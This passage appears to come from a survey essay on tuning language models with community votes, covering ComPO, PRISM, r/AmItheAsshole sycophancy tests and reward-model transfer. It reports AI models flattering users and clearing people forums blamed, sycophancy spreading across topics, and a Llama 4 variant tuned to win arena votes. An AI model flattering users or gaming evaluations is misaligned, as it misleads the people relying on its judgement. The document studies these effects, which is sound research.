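The ratings in the last column take length into account. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a reply. This was true even though the models in the 2023 data had been told to stay under 50 words, to reduce the influence of length on people's choices.

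Tuning therefore increased the three traits that people rewarded. Specific answers are useful, but people may later regret rewarding flattery. The changes are small on a ten-point scale. They show what a varied group of individuals rewards, since PRISM participants don't share a forum or its rules.

The researchers also included a topic that the 2023 data had not covered, the participants' emotional wellbeing. People preferred the tuned models by about as much on this topic as on the others, so the models' habits probably carried over to it as well.

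### ComPO: training with and without the community's name

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, ran the most direct experiment on communities' votes. Their dataset, CompRed, has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They looked for groups of subreddits that discuss similar topics but have different norms or values, such as r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal. They used SHP's timing rule and required the winning comment to have at least twice the other's score. They took at most five pairs from each thread and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, which limits how much a model can learn from length alone.

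The researchers trained separate models for finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Each started as Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They first trained it to imitate the preferred comments through supervised fine-tuning, then used DPO for preference tuning. They did this twice, once with the subreddit's name in front of every question and once without it. They called the full method with names ComPO, for community preference optimization.

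To compare two models, they showed GPT-4 a question, the name of the subreddit it came from and an answer from each model, and asked which answer would get more upvotes there. These are the win rates:

| Topic | Subreddits | Imitation only: named against unnamed | After preference tuning: named against unnamed | ComPO: wrong name against right name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 11 | 49.6% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
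| Science | 71 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 5 | 55.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63 | 50.4% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 52.2% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

A win rate of 50% means that the subreddit's name made no difference. After imitation alone, the name made little or no difference in every topic except history. After preference tuning, the model with names won 55% to 62% of the time. When the researchers gave ComPO the name of a random subreddit from the same topic, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with the answers it gave under the right name. The loss was largest in politics.

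Giving the model the community's name helped more when the question didn't reveal which community it came from. In the *VASTU* tests, a pooled model also did well without being told the forum.

These gains may be smaller than they appear. Kumar and colleagues also trained reward models on the same data and tested how well they predicted real votes. Adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy by only 0.1 points in science, 0.3 in finance, 0.8 in politics, 1.1 in history and 1.2 in gender and sexuality. All the models scored between 63% and 67%. The name helped far less in predicting members' votes than in producing answers that GPT-4 judged they would like. GPT-4 was given the subreddit's name when judging, so it may have favored answers that fit a stereotype of the community.

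The win rates are also inconsistent with each other. In politics, the preference-tuned model without names beat the named imitation model 61.4% of the time, and ComPO beat the preference-tuned model 59.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply that ComPO should beat the imitation model about 70% of the time, but it won only 62.0%, barely more than the model without names did. The same pattern appeared in the other topics, so the advantage of naming the community depends a good deal on which comparison one trusts.

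Human ratings support a modest advantage for ComPO. For each of eight subreddits, at least three raters predicted which of two answers would get more upvotes. They chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and that of the preference-tuned model without subreddit names 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. ComPO's lead was larger on r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%) and r/AskWomen (51.1% against 36.7%), while the results for history were mixed.

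Most of these raters were stand-ins for community members. The researchers looked for Reddit users who resembled the members, such as conservatives for r/Conservative, but only 58% of them visited the subreddit even occasionally. The others were asked to browse it for five to ten minutes before rating. Agreement between raters was fairly low, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models were also weak. At least one of the three raters marked 14.2% of ComPO's answers as gibberish or repetitive, and 18.8% of the other model's. A current model would write better answers, but it might know the subreddits well enough to gain less from training on their votes.

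Some of the published answers differ in substance, not just in tone. When someone on r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources, the model without names recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, while ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. On r/AskALiberal, the model without names defended profiling at airports as pragmatic, while ComPO objected to searching people because of their race. But the researchers picked these examples from cases in which every rater preferred ComPO, and they didn't count how often the two models gave different advice.

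ComPO also changes its answers when given a different subreddit name, so it has not taken on the character of any one community. Because Kumar and colleagues tested it only on questions from the subreddits it was trained on, their results don't show whether votes from r/Conservative would affect how a model talks about cooking.

### A model tuned for arena voters

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this wasn't the model people could download. LMArena then complained that Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

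LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

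Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid such versions. Meta did not say what data it had used, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model on votes from the site or knew what voters there like. Either way, the two versions of the model differed noticeably in style. The one made to please voters gave answers with the length and formatting that LMArena voters reward, though nobody reported that it gave different advice.

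### Changing a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured what models recommend rather than how they write. Throughout training, they repeatedly asked small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had a quick and often large effect. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These changes matched the training data. Across topics, 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

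Preference tuning on two standard datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, usually changed the models' stances less. The researchers call its effect minimal, which seems a little too strong because one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. They found that the effect was often small because the two answers in a pair mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style, so the choices between them contained little information about which stance to prefer.

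To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because supervised fine-tuning had already made it supportive. The effect also depended on the algorithm. With the same supportive answers preferred, SimPO raised support by 15 points, and PPO, which uses a separate reward model and penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point, barely changed the stance.

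Forum votes may teach values better than these standard datasets do, because real people wrote the answers and some of them disagree. But within one subreddit, both comments in a pair may express the community's view. If everyone who answers on r/Conservative is conservative, the votes only rank conservative answers. A model would then learn the community's politics mainly by imitating its answers. That makes one result of the ComPO experiment puzzling, because naming the political subreddits made so little difference after imitation training. One possible reason is that Kumar and colleagues measured likely upvotes rather than stances.

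Researchers have also trained models on text from particular communities without using votes. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), for example, used comments and replies from polarized political subreddits to tune a Llama 2 chat model.

The strongest evidence on partisan text comes from Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of Qwen3 on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sets covered the same 52,304 articles. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing profiles then argued with each model for five turns, and LLM judges recorded whether the model accepted the users' arguments.

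The 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Two encyclopedias should be fairly similar in tone, so these results suggest that the political content of the text changed how the models judged arguments. But the experiment only used articles and debates about politics.

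Forum text in pretraining can have a less predictable effect. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports on models pretrained on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. More 4chan text made the pretrained models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, as long as the proportion of 4chan text didn't exceed a certain level. Developers can't assume that a finished model will behave like the forums in its pretraining data.

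### What the pretrained model contributes

Christian and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that a reward model inherits its preferences from the language model it is built on. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs, so the reward model starts with whatever associations the language model already had.

The researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. They then compared the scores for two groups of words from a psychological word list. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern achieving one's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships with other people.

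Across 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the *worst* thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. Communion words therefore outnumbered agency words in both groups, but by less in the Llama-based models. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce these words.

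Differences in the ten reward models' training data might have explained the contrast, so Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma model's scores rose for words like "choice" and the Llama model's scores rose for words like "families". It then stayed about the same.

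With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More pairs reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. That wasn't enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favored communion more strongly than Gemma did. Two reward models from another group still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve part of the original model.

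Few forums can supply that much data, and no subreddit in SHP does. But 100,000 is probably not a fixed threshold. General preference data rarely includes choices between freedom and love, while Bhatia and colleagues changed a model's stances with fewer than 10,000 pairs that directly addressed them. A small community could probably have a large effect on questions where its votes clearly favor one side, and very little effect on others.

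Inherited values can't explain the changes in the *PRISM-X* experiment, because Kirk and colleagues compared tuned models with the model they started from. But inheritance can explain why two developers who train on the same community's votes end up with different chatbots. Someone who sees only the finished chatbot can't tell which of its values came from the votes. Christian and colleagues measured mostly one-word answers from reward models, so it is unclear how much a preference for "freedom" over "love" affects longer answers, such as advice about a divorce.

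### Spread to other topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested how far a habit spreads beyond the subject on which a model learned it. They trained five models from several families to imitate answers with one of two bad habits, dangerous advice or sycophancy. Each model trained on one subject, such as medicine or law, and then answered questions on others. An LLM judge counted how often the habit appeared. The results followed a simple formula:

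Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The numbers a and b depend on the two subjects. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a model that gives dangerous advice in 84% of its medical answers will do so in about 69% of its answers on the other subject. If a is still 0 but b is 1, the two rates are equal.

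A model that learned to flatter people who asked about the law flattered people about as often when they asked about money, security or sport. Dangerous advice spread less evenly. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned the habit less well. Training only the last few layers of the network limited the spread of dangerous advice but not of sycophancy.

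This is worrying because the PRISM participants rewarded sycophancy. If a community upvotes flattering replies about skincare, a model trained on those votes may flatter people about their business plans too. But Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers written to display the habit. Votes give a much weaker signal because many winning comments don't flatter anyone, so the same formula may not apply.

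Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated why some habits stay tied to the context in which a model learned them. They trained 120 models, each with one of four habits and one of 15 instructions at the start of every conversation. One habit, mentioning goblins, was inspired by a problem OpenAI had. Before training, the researchers measured how far each instruction shifted the model's internal activity from its usual state. The larger the shift, the more the habit stayed tied to that instruction (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

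Developers who train on forum votes without naming the forum are probably changing the model's default behavior, which affects almost everything it does. Putting the subreddit's name before each question, as ComPO does, might limit some habits to prompts that include the name. But a short name may not shift the model far enough from its default behavior for this to work, and Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether their models' habits spread to prompts without a subreddit name.

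A model trained on a community's preferences may change its answers on unrelated topics without acquiring that community's values. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favorite teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, for instance, and both sometimes gave gay marriage a very low rating.

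When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. One explained its support for abortion with a sentence about tacos. The training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model usually avoids, or it may have made them less coherent. If Terry had trained only the southern model, readers could have mistaken its answer on gun rights for evidence that it had learned southern politics.

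### Style, values and lasting change

A habit is more than surface style if it changes what a model recommends, and it is more lasting if it survives contrary instructions and further training. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to accept harmful requests and then told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. Most users could probably stop a model from using emojis much more easily by asking it to.

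Preference tuning can also suppress a model's earlier habits without removing them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model, less toxic. They found that the tuned model bypassed the mechanisms that produce toxic text but still had them, and a simple change to the model made it toxic again. Tuning on a community's preferences might likewise suppress a model's earlier character without replacing it.

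Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of a model on votes from two communities with different values, such as r/raisedbynarcissists and a forum that puts family unity first. They could ask both copies about subjects neither forum discusses, such as a dispute between business partners. To separate values from style, they could rewrite all the answers in the same tone and at the same length before comparing the advice. To see which differences last, they could tell each copy to ignore its forum's norms, or train both further on unrelated data, and ask again.

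Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Kumar and colleagues used real communities' votes but stayed within the communities' own topics, and the studies of how habits spread used answers that researchers had written or selected to display a habit. Reddit's moral verdicts would suit such a test because people there vote on who is in the wrong.

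## Moral judgements learned from an advice forum

r/AmItheAsshole is a subreddit where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. It has about 24.5 million members. AI researchers first used its posts to train models that make moral judgements. More recently, they have used its verdicts to test chatbots for sycophancy. In these tests, a model that clears someone the forum condemned has made a mistake, so the results depend on how good the forum's verdicts are.

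### How the forum reaches a verdict

Each commenter can give one of five verdicts, usually with a reason. The definitions below follow *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). The shares come from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which counted the verdicts in comments on 2,500 posts from late 2018 and early 2019.

| Verdict | Who is at fault | Share of comments |
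| --- | --- | --- |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The poster | 29.8% |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Both | 4.8% |
| INFO ("Not Enough Info") | Can't tell yet | 2.1% |

After 18 hours, a bot gives the post an official verdict. The comment with the most votes decides the verdict, as WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* explains, so a post that split commenters almost evenly can get the same label as one they all agreed on. Early comments have their usual advantage, and in the winter of 2022–23 the top comment appeared, on average, less than 15 minutes after the post.

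Commenters hear only the poster's side. In one post in *Scruples*, the poster describes closing the door on a salesperson before he could speak. All seven commenters sided with the poster, and the dataset records this as seven judgements that the salesperson was in the wrong. The commenters may only have meant that the poster had done nothing wrong. Peter Ditto, a psychologist interviewed for VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*, said that people who get the same information as the person who acted tend to think like that person. This may be one reason commenters clear most posters, though people may also be more likely to post when they expect to be cleared.

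Commenters can withhold judgement by writing INFO, but they rarely do. The forum's rules prohibit posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022).

In August 2019, VICE surveyed more than 15,000 of the forum's users with help from its moderators. Of those who answered, 77% were aged 18 to 34, 68% lived in North America, more than 80% were white, and about three-quarters placed themselves left of centre. Nearly 70% had never married, which may affect how they judge disputes about marriage. Over half had never posted or commented, and 39% came mainly for entertainment, while 2.7% came mainly to help the poster. The respondents chose to take part and the forum was much smaller then, so these figures may not describe today's members.

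The verdicts may also vary with who is asking. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that commenters were more likely to blame posters who said they were men than posters who said they were women. Commenters may judge men more harshly, or men may post about worse behaviour. In either case, a model trained on the verdicts could learn to judge men more harshly.

### From the forum to Delphi

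*Scruples*, an early attempt to turn the forum into training data, contains 32,766 posts and 626,714 judgements. Lourie and colleagues counted how many direct replies gave each verdict, ignoring the official verdicts and the upvotes. This gave every commenter equal weight and recorded disagreement, although half of the posts had eight judgements or fewer.

Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how commenters would divide. When an ordinary classifier gives YTA a probability of 50%, it can mean that commenters will probably split evenly, or that they will probably agree but the classifier can't predict on which verdict. To separate these cases, the researchers changed the last layer of their models to output a range of possible splits. A narrow range around 50% means that commenters will probably disagree, while a wide range means that the model can't predict the split.

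Dilemmas, the second part of *Scruples*, contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the titles of posts. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked the less ethical action in each pair. In one example, all five workers thought it was worse to ask a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers did not see the stories behind the actions, and those stories might have changed their judgement of the library request.

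*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) also combined situations from the forum with judgements from paid workers. It drew on r/AmItheAsshole, r/confessions, a collection of short everyday stories and the American advice column Dear Abby, according to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025). The dataset consists of "rules of thumb" about social behaviour, each paired with an action and a judgement. *Social Chemistry 101* presents these rules as a record of what people think, not as a prescription of what is right or wrong.

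Delphi, the best-known model trained on this data, judges short descriptions of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It learned from 1.7 million judgements in five datasets. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), three of these relied entirely or substantially on r/AmItheAsshole: *Scruples*, *Social Chemistry 101* and Moral Stories, which builds on *Social Chemistry 101*. Delphi used only the Dilemmas part of *Scruples*, so from these three datasets it learned paid workers' opinions about situations that forum members had described, rather than the forum's own verdicts.

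On examples held out of training, Delphi gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It could also take context into account. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child OK, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The Carnegie Council reported, however, that the public demo approved of spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents but called $15 billion wasteful, and that visitors easily got it to make racist and sexist statements. Delphi's developers added a disclaimer within days.

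### Description or prescription?

Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe is right. Talat and colleagues replied that it was prescriptive. A sociologist can report that most people in a survey disapprove of something without taking a side, but Delphi's answer was "It's wrong", with no mention of who thought so, and this tells the user what to do.

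Talat and colleagues also objected to treating the average opinion as the correct one. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that the average of many people's guesses of an ox's weight was very close to the true figure. This works because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. But the average answer to a moral question often only reflects the majority's view. They gave the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those people's judgements could learn to approve of discrimination.

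The Delphi researchers presented the diversity of their data as a strength, but Talat and colleagues questioned how diverse it was, since most of the annotators whose background was known were white and American. They added that diversity helps a survey but is a problem for a model that has to give one answer, because people's judgements conflict. People settle these conflicts by arguing, and they can hold each other to account for what they say. Users could not argue with Delphi, and it was unclear who was responsible for its judgements.

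In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defended learning from examples. They argued that AI systems already made decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and could not yet apply abstract principles to complicated cases. They also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that we should sometimes revise a moral theory because it conflicts with common judgements, and sometimes reject a popular judgement because it is unjust. They presented Delphi as a first step, covering only the part of this process that starts from people's judgements. The version published in 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, points out that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions.

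Appealing to Rawls means conceding much of the criticism, because a model that learns only from majority judgements cannot reject an unjust one. The argument about abstract principles has also weakened, since developers now train chatbots on written principles. Talat and colleagues' objection applies less to a model that reports how people's judgements divide, as the *Scruples* models do, because someone who learns that 70% of commenters would blame them can at least ask who the commenters are.

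### The forum's verdicts as a test for flattery

Researchers now ask chatbots to judge the forum's posts and compare their answers with the forum's verdicts. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 where it didn't, and treated the top comment as the right answer. On average, eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had assigned blame, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. In one case, someone had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top commenter explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home.

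In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a larger project by some of the same researchers, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which the forum had condemned the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51% of them. The human baseline was 0% because the researchers had selected only posts with that verdict, so a model could disagree with the forum only by being more lenient. Even a judge who was as strict as the forum overall, but disagreed with it about particular cases, would look lenient on this test. The researchers acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms and say they didn't intend them as a definition of ideal behaviour.

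They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people to test the effects of flattering advice. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, much as the PRISM participants had rewarded flattery. The advice clearly influenced people, but it is harder to tell whether it misled them, because nobody independent had established who was at fault in these conflicts.

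*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgements with the full range of commenters' opinions. The study used 1,618 dilemmas from late 2024, reworded to hide their source, and collected as many judgements from each model as there were comments. Models matched the commenters well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" judgements from GPT models differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points, and the models often chose "acceptable" nearly every time. Much of the models' apparent kindness may therefore come from cases that the commenters find difficult.

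The models also cited a narrower range of values in their reasoning than the commenters did. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

A model's verdict also depends on how someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from early 2025, along with edited versions. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, not much more often than asking the same question again did. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed it 24.3% of the time. Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made the models blame the narrator *more*.

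The researcher's instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The sample for this test had equal numbers of four verdicts, so it contained a larger share of unusual cases than the forum does. Even so, a single figure for how often a model disagrees with the forum depends partly on how the researchers asked.

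### Is the model flattering or the forum harsh?

If a model is gentler than the forum, it may be flattering the user, or the forum may be too harsh. Comparing the two can't show which, but other people's judgements of the same posts provide independent evidence. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online and asked each to judge five posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Even when a model had also blamed the poster, participants judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. They would probably have cleared posters more often where the model disagreed with the forum. Some of the 42% and 51% in the earlier tests is therefore probably disagreement that many people would share.

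It also helps to change who is asking. A flattering model should be kinder to a user who says "I did this" than to the same person described by someone else. Isley and colleagues gave models both versions of each story and calculated a score:

score = 0.5 + (share of cases with more blame in the third person − share with less) / 2

A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't favour the user on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they didn't favour the user and were perhaps slightly stricter. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, scored 0.56, so the third-person version increased the blame 12 percentage points more often than it reduced it.

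These results are compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. A change in point of view can alter many verdicts without favouring the user overall, if about as many become harsher as become kinder. But they also cite an earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of conflicts when each side presented its own view. Affirming both sides is better evidence of flattery than disagreeing with the forum is, though it may be the right answer when neither side is to blame.

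The score is also limited because a model that excuses everyone would get 0.5, and because the third-person version still omits whatever the poster left out. A better test would add the other party's account, check whether the model's judgement changes when it should, and have people outside the forum judge the fuller story.

The forum does seem harsh in tone. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite top comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still blaming them. Participants rated the rewrites 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the poster was in the wrong liked them even more. But the rewrites also scored higher on standard measures of "social sycophancy", which count features such as validation and indirect language. A developer who trained a model to score low on those measures could make it ruder without making it more honest.

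However, changing a model's tone can also change its judgement. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means it began to favour the user. When they had it answer first and then revise only the tone, the score was 0.48.

There is less evidence about whether people in other cultures would agree with the forum. Isley and colleagues' participants judged the same posts, but the researchers didn't set out to compare countries. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested models on 847 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and on moral scenarios from a Chinese benchmark, with translations in both directions. The two sets differ in source and structure as well as culture, so a difference in results could have several causes. To find out whether people in other cultures share the forum's verdicts, researchers could ask people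 in China and the United States to judge the same posts, such as one about an adult who refuses to let their parents move in.

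## How well preferences learned in one community predict another's

Developers seldom have enough votes from the people who will use a model, so they rely on transfer, which means using preferences learned in one community or dataset to judge or produce answers for another. If people everywhere want much the same things from an answer, such as clarity and relevance, transfer should work well. It should fail on features that communities value differently. For example, a model that has learned from a gaming forum to reward jokes will misjudge answers on r/AskHistorians.

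### Learning faster from later data

The best case for transfer comes from preference model pre-training. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first trained reward models on comparison pairs from public websites, then on a much smaller set for a particular task. They hoped to need fewer expensive paid comparisons.

The researchers made the pairs from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia editors' repairs of suspected vandalism. They gave every Stack Exchange answer with a negative vote total a score of −1. Each Reddit pair was two comment chains that differed only in the last comment, and the votes on that comment decided which chain was better. These pairs record quite different judgements. A Wikipedia editor removes text because it is misleading or irrelevant, while a Reddit voter may just find one comment funnier than another.

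The researchers then trained the reward models further on seven other tasks and measured their accuracy. One task was to predict which of two summaries people preferred. Another, HellaSwag, was to pick the right ending for a passage over wrong ones written by a language model. The other five tested ethical judgement, covering commonsense morality, duty, justice, virtue and utilitarianism. They left r/AmItheAsshole out of the Reddit data because it overlaps with the commonsense morality test.

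Training on the websites helped most when there was little data for the new task. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. In most tests, the gain in accuracy was significant up to roughly 10,000 pairs. Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia each helped on their own, even with tasks that had little in common with them.

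Two of the researchers' other findings suggest that the preferences of voters on these sites differ from other people's. A reward model trained only on comparisons between Reddit comments usually did worse on summaries and HellaSwag than one that skipped this stage. Training it only to imitate the better comments made almost no difference, but doing both at once helped. The researchers suspect that comparisons alone teach a model shortcuts, such as preferring a certain length or certain common words, and that imitation makes it take the rest of the language into account.

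The models also did better when the researchers trained them to label answer A as good and answer B as bad, each on its own, rather than to score A above B. This discards part of the ranking, but it raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model trained on one ranking has to "unscramble" it when the next task ranks answers differently, and that labels of good and bad leave less to undo.

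One experiment tested how training a reward model on one set of preferences affects how well it later learns another. Researchers put 676 meaningless two-letter symbols in a random order, which they treated as the correct ranking. They first trained models on versions of this ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then on the correct one. Models learned the correct ranking more slowly the more swaps the first version had, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no earlier training. Earlier training that only labelled the top half good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as the version with 40 swaps. Nobody knows how many swaps would correspond to the difference between Reddit's preferences and those of Anthropic's paid workers, but the experiment shows that training first on the wrong community's preferences can be worse than skipping that stage.

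Training a reward model on forum votes first can reduce the number of paid comparisons it needs, even when forum members and the paid judges partly disagree, because the later comparisons correct the model. But they correct it only on what they cover. If they contain little about relationships, for example, the model probably keeps some of the preferences it learned from r/relationship_advice, and a test on summaries would not detect them.

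### Predicting another audience's choices

A harder test is to predict a community's votes without training on any of them. Stanford warns about testing a model on a subreddit unrelated to its training data, such as training on r/AskCulinary and testing on r/AskCarGuys, but gives no accuracy figure for this example.

A single model trained on all 18 subreddits in SHP picked the preferred comment 72–73% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model's advantage over guessing was twice as large on the easiest subreddit as on the hardest. These results don't show how well preferences transfer between communities, because the model had trained on other posts from every subreddit in the test. Pooled training can work well under those conditions, as it did in the *VASTU* tests. The range may reflect differences in how close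 the votes were, since a comment with ten times its rival's score is easier to pick than one with a small lead. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall figure wouldn't know which communities the model predicted badly.

The best figures on transfer between audiences are about jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used three sets of comparisons. The first came from Reddit votes on jokes. The second came from workers recruited through the company Scale AI, who labelled jokes written by people and by language models. The third was 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a site where visitors compare one-liners written by models.

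The researchers asked a language model to describe how the two jokes in each pair differed, and condensed its descriptions into 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. The language model then judged which joke in a pair had more of each feature, and a simple statistical model learned how much each feature mattered to each audience. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on ScaleAI | Tested on Humor Arena |
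| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| ScaleAI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model did very well on Reddit and hardly better than guessing anywhere else. The ScaleAI model was more accurate on Reddit than on ScaleAI's held-out pairs, probably because the ScaleAI choices are hard to predict; no model got more than 64% of them right.

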